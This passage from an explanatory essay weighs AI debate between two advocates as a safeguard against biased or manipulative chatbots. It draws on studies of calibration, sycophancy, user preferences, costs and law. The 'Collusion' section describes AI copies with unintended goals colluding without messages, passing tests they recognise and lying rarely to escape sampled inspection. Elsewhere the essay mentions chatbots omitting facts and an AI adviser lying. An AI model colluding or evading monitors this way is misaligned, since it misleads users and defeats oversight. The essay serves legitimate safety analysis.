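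If the persuasion result holds for people, a self-debate will favor the model's own view. Suppose, as in the earlier toy model, that arguing for the truth is worth 100 Elo points, and that arguing for the model's own view is worth another 100. When the model's view is right, the true side has both advantages and wins 76% of debates. When the model's view is wrong, the advantages cancel and the true side wins 50%. With a model that is right on 80% of questions, users would be right 71% of the time, compared with 64% without the second advantage. Average accuracy would improve, but users would do worse on the questions the model gets wrong, where they most need an opposing advocate.

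Using two different models removes the bias toward a model's own view only when the models disagree, because each can then argue for the side it favors. If both hold the same mistaken view, one of them still has to argue against it.

Letting the advocates choose their sides wouldn't solve this either. When Carro and colleagues told models that the judge was likely to hold the opposite view, the models often switched to the judge's side. Two copies that knew a user's opinions might therefore both choose the side the user already agreed with.

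### When both advocates expect to win

A user might hope to learn something from how confident each advocate is. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested whether that confidence is reliable. Ten models held three-round debates on six policy motions and privately estimated their chance of winning after each speech. Only one side can win, so two well-calibrated estimates should add up to about 100%.

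| Debate | Average estimate at the start | Average estimate at the end | Both sides at 75% or more at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

The models became more confident after reading their opponents' arguments. Even the copies that correctly put their chances of winning at 50% at the start drifted upward. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, human college debaters were also overconfident, putting their chances at 65% on average. The models in this experiment are now old, and current ones may be better calibrated.

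An advocate can expect to win with a false case, so its estimate of winning is not an estimate of whether the claim is true. If both advocates are "80% sure", their confidence doesn't help the user choose between them, and it may be a long time before either concedes. A product could hide the advocates' confidence and show an estimate from a copy of the model that had no side to defend. That copy would not be under pressure to win, but it would still have the model's blind spots.

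### Collusion

Two copies might leave out the same fact through collusion as well as ignorance. Davidson called collusion "a big potential pitfall of debate". The owner could cause it by training both advocates to treat the company's own trial of the supplement as reliable. It could also come from the model itself, if training had left it with a goal its developers didn't intend. Two copies with such a goal might collude without exchanging messages, because each could predict what the other would do by considering what it would do itself.

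A user can't tell collusion from shared ignorance, because in both cases neither advocate mentions the trial's flaw. A tester could distinguish them by asking a copy of the model with no assigned side about the trial. If that copy describes the flaw but neither advocate raises it, ignorance can't be the reason. A more careful test would put a document that damages one side's case in both advocates' files and check whether the other side uses it. A model that recognised the test could still pass it and collude later.

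Davidson suggests making collusion harder by dividing the work among many limited systems. His detectors, which would plan only a short way ahead, would have less opportunity to cooperate with an advocate than a general-purpose model would. He also proposes that people closely examine a random sample of disputed cases. If advocates collude in 1 debate in 100, a sample of 100 debates has a 63% chance of including at least one case of collusion. If they collude in 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 10%. Davidson acknowledges that a system could therefore escape detection by lying rarely, when the stakes are high. A seller's chatbot could do this by colluding only about its own products, so inspectors should check debates about those products far more often than others.

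The experiments with human judges measured accuracy and persuasion, so they would reveal collusion only if it lowered those scores. The likelihood of collusion in a consumer product is therefore unknown.

### Making the advocates differ

The strongest reason to use models from two vendors is that the vendors have different owners. A second company has no reason to protect the first one's supplement, although its model may differ in skill from the first, a problem that using two copies of one model avoids. The benefit disappears when the vendors' interests coincide. For example, advocates from two AI companies might omit the same arguments about whether governments should tax AI companies.

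If two models are meant to cover gaps in each other's knowledge, measuring how much their errors differ is more useful than checking whether they come from different families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes fact-checking systems in which a second model audits the first one's work. An auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than one from the same family. The system whose errors differed most from the judge's beat the judge by 10 points, while the one whose errors were most similar beat it by 3. The difference came from pairing a decisive model with a reluctant one. The comparison covered only six systems, so the evidence is only suggestive.

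Training the same model again is a poor substitute for using a different model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two AI judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24.

Giving the advocates sources may help more than using two different models. Suppose searching the medical literature lowers each advocate's chance of missing the decisive fact from 20% to 5%. Even if they always missed it together, both would miss it only 5% of the time, compared with 11% for two different models without sources. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus.

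Search can also introduce shared errors. If both advocates use the same search engine, they will read the same first page of results, and the seller may have written most of it. A company could give one advocate the registries where researchers record their trials and the other the complaints to regulators, then let each read what the other found. This would work with two copies of one model, because the differences would come from the documents. Rahman and colleagues gave their advocates reference sources but didn't test whether separate sets would have helped.

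People could also write the briefs. Human forecasters' errors overlap much less than the models' do, so experts may know things that every model misses. That is partly a guess, because the low correlations are between people, not between people and models. A brief written by a person would probably lose in a direct contest against an AI advocate's. The AI system in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) won 17 of 20 simulated debates against cases written by people, although the judge was another AI, which may have preferred the system's style. It would be better for experts to supply the facts and an AI advocate to argue from them.

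Experts could write briefs for the most common user questions, though not for all of them. At one working day per brief, two people could cover 500 popular supplements and medical claims in about a year, but somebody would have to revise the briefs as new trials came out.

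## Whether people would use it and what it costs

Good briefs and independent advocates protect only users who are willing to hear the other side. People say they want honesty from AI. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. But when people use chatbots, they tend to prefer ones that agree with them.

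### Demand for disagreement

In a 2026 University of Michigan study of 482 US adults, people became more confident in their views when a chatbot agreed with them. Disagreement did not make them less confident, and they wanted to use the disagreeing chatbot less. If these effects added up, a debate between one advocate who agrees with the user and one who disagrees would make the user more confident in their existing view. Something similar happened in the COVID-19 experiment, where debates made mainstream judges who kept a wrong answer more confident in it.

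Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. One version was told to put accuracy first and to change its position only for new evidence or a good reason. Two were told to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly, and the fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6% and the most agreeable one 8.7%.

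Participants still found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The agreeable versions scored no better than the ordinary one, so a company would gain little by adding flattery but might lose users by removing it. Unlike the Michigan researchers, Naveed and Fain found that people who had talked to the more critical chatbot were more likely to end up less confident. This may be because that chatbot judged each claim on its merits and could agree when the user was right, whereas an advocate whose job is to disagree may be easier to dismiss.

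People also tend to choose agreement when they can compare. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly about personal matters with three unlabelled AI systems. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeing one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The other 45% preferred the neutral or challenging AI, which is a sizeable audience for a two-sided product. More people might want a challenge on a factual question than on a personal problem.

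Companies have a commercial reason to side with the majority. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with an agreeing AI made people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship, but they still trusted and preferred that AI.

### Who would ask for a second advocate

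These results suggest that the people an assistant has influenced most are the least likely to look for another opinion. In one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeing or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the agreeing one felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough. The difference was modest (d = 0.26), so the typical person in that group felt this more strongly than about 60% of the other group. They were thinking about a friend, partner or relative, but the same feeling could easily make a second AI seem unnecessary.

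Suppose an assistant has firmly convinced 100 of its 1,000 users of something false. If 20% of the other 900 ask for an opposing advocate but only 5% of the convinced do, the company will run 185 debates, and only five will reach misled users. At that rate, the 33-point advantage that debate had over a false case presented alone in the COVID-19 experiment would shrink to less than two points across all 100 misled users.

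The experiments on AI debate can't show whether people would choose to use it, because the researchers assigned people to debates. A realistic trial would offer the debate as an option, count how many people accepted, and measure the beliefs of everyone offered it, including those who ignored the offer.

Longer use may not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people talk to either an agreeing or a neutral AI every other day for three weeks. People with the agreeing AI felt increasingly understood by it, but they did not become more certain of their views than people with the neutral one. So a user could become more attached to one assistant without becoming harder to persuade, if someone could get them to listen to another.

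### Time and money

Sessions in the COVID-19 experiment averaged about 11 minutes, while people who read a single ChatGPT explanation in the experiment by Si and colleagues took about one minute per claim. At 11 minutes each, debates on ten chatbot questions a day would take nearly two hours.

An ordinary answer takes one model call, but a three-round debate takes at least six, because each of the two advocates needs one per round. If each speech is 150 words, the advocates write 900 words, or about 1,200 tokens (the pieces of words that companies charge for). At an illustrative price of £10 per million tokens, this costs a little over a penny. Hidden reasoning, web searches and processing earlier speeches again could make the debate ten times as expensive, but the user's time would still cost far more, since ten extra minutes are worth £2 at £12 an hour.

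Whether a debate is worth £2 depends on the assistant. If a seller's chatbot is promoting a useless £30 supplement, a 33-percentage-point improvement in users' answers saves them about £10 each on average. If the assistant is honest and right 90% of the time, users would spend ten minutes on the debate and get a worse result on average.

Davidson wrote in passing that full debate isn't practical for chatbots, without giving figures. These estimates support him if he meant a debate on every question, but not if he also meant debates on occasional expensive or risky decisions.

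### When to start a debate

A company that starts debates only when users ask for them avoids wasting users' time but misses most of the people who need one. Starting debates by default reaches those people, but some will skip the debate or switch to a rival chatbot that agrees with them. Introducing the opponent with a warning that the assistant is biased could make things worse, since the strongest warning DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made people more reluctant (d = −0.20).

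A company could start debates only when a detector finds signs of manipulation. Davidson suggests that a detector could show a warning, for example that a deceptive AI is three times as likely as a truthful one to use a particular technique in that context. But if only 1% of conversations involve deception, the chance of deception after such a warning is still only about 3%, so 33 of every 34 debates started this way would be false alarms. A detector could reduce false alarms by waiting for several signs, but it would then miss more deception. Davidson also considers detectors that learn patterns people can't understand. These might catch more deception, but nobody could check why they flagged a conversation.

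A detector would also miss an assistant that misleads people only by what it leaves out. Debates could instead start whenever a conversation turns to a large purchase, a medical decision or the company's own products. Nobody would then have to judge the assistant's intentions. But this rule would not have started a debate for the politician whose AI adviser lied about an aide, because a question about a colleague's loyalty fits none of those topics.

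The company that owns the assistant is a poor choice to run the trigger when its own sales are at stake. A browser or phone could run it instead, but its maker could then read people's conversations about their health and politics.

A company has to choose between a live opponent and a prepared brief. Experts can check a prepared brief before anyone reads it, and the company can reuse it for every user who asks about the same supplement. But a brief can't respond to the assistant's particular claims or the user's follow-up questions. A single live objection is a compromise. It needs only one extra model call and about 40 seconds of reading, and it kept nearly all of a critic's benefit in experiments with AI judges.

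A lighter option is to help users check the answer themselves. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even if it is badly wrong, and that verification tools made them more sceptical (reported by McVerry, 2026, in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). But the benefit may depend on the tool, since online research backfired in the second study by Recchia and colleagues.

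### Products that show more than one model

Some services, such as Chatbot Arena, already show people several models' answers. In February 2026 the AI search company Perplexity introduced Model Council, which sends a question to three models and has a model combine their answers and point out where they differ. Neither service assigns the models opposing sides, and people's preferences between answers don't show whether they ended up believing the right one.

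*Beyond Detection*, by Han, Ma and colleagues, describes a website that comes closer to two-sided debate. A user enters a claim, and two teams of four AI agents argue for and against it, using evidence from Wikipedia. A panel of AI judges then gives a verdict. In tests with GPT-4o, the verdict was right on 77.9% of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had assessed.

The researchers also tested how the debates influenced people. Each of 200 participants judged ten true and ten false claims. Half of the participants saw only claims the system had judged correctly, and the other half saw only claims it had got wrong. Participants read either the full debate with its verdict, the Snopes article, both or neither. The table averages the published figures for true and false claims.

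| What people read besides the claim | Right when the system was right | Right when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 64.2% |
| AI debate and verdict | 80.8% | 47.0% |
| Snopes article | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| Both | 90.2% | 71.8% |

When the verdict was wrong, people who had read arguments for both answers did worse than people who had read nothing. The wrong verdict also reduced the benefit of the Snopes article. A debate that ends with the system's own verdict therefore has much the same risk as a single assistant. But no group read the debate without the verdict, so the test can't show whether the arguments or the verdict misled people.

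If the system is right 77.9% of the time, these results imply that people who read its debates would be right about 73% of the time. That is better than the 65% they would manage without help, but worse than copying the system's verdict.

Han and colleagues also found some evidence that reading debates teaches people to judge for themselves. Participants later assessed ten new claims without help, and those who had read debates were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% of those who had read nothing. But each group had only 25 people, and the debate group included only those whose debates had ended in correct verdicts.

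### Measuring success without an agreed answer

Researchers can't calculate accuracy for a question such as how a country should reform its taxes. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose comparing an AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll. Organisers of such a poll survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

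The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 people each chat with one of six AI models, three-quarters of them about some of the proposals and the rest about travel. The proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the policy chats, both for national politics (p = 0.02) and for rules about chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel chats showed no such pattern.

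On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have agreed with users more than a person with opposing views would, though they didn't test this. Two AI advocates would be more like the competing experts in a poll, so running the same test with a debate would show whether adding an opponent narrows the gap.

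A debate could score poorly on this measure without manipulating anyone. If two equal advocates cancel each other out, average opinion won't move, even on proposals where the polls produced a large shift. An assistant could also score well by manipulating people in the direction opinion moved in the poll. Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to match the polls, partly because the experts who write the briefing materials have to decide what to include. They also left out topics such as immigration, where the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

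They recommend looking closely at any difference from the polls that benefits the company that made the model. This would be a useful check on a developer's chatbot when people discuss how to regulate AI. It wouldn't help with most products, such as sleep supplements, because there are no deliberative polls on them to compare against. User ratings of the conversation can't replace this check, because participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures, yet it changed their views about as much.

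### Legal duties

No current law appears to require a chatbot to present an opposing view. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that sells a £30 supplement by listing only true, favourable facts. The American contract rules on ideological neutrality require only neutral answers, which a single assistant can give.

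Other media have had stronger duties. From 1949 to 1987, the US fairness doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and include contrasting views. American advertisements for prescription drugs must still give a fair balance of benefits and risks, but the company that sells the drug writes both parts, so the advertisement is a two-sided message in which nobody challenges how the company describes the risks.

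A general American law requiring chatbots to present opposing views would probably face a constitutional challenge. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. A narrower rule for chatbots that recommend their owner's products would probably be easier to defend, because American law gives commercial advertising less protection than political speech.
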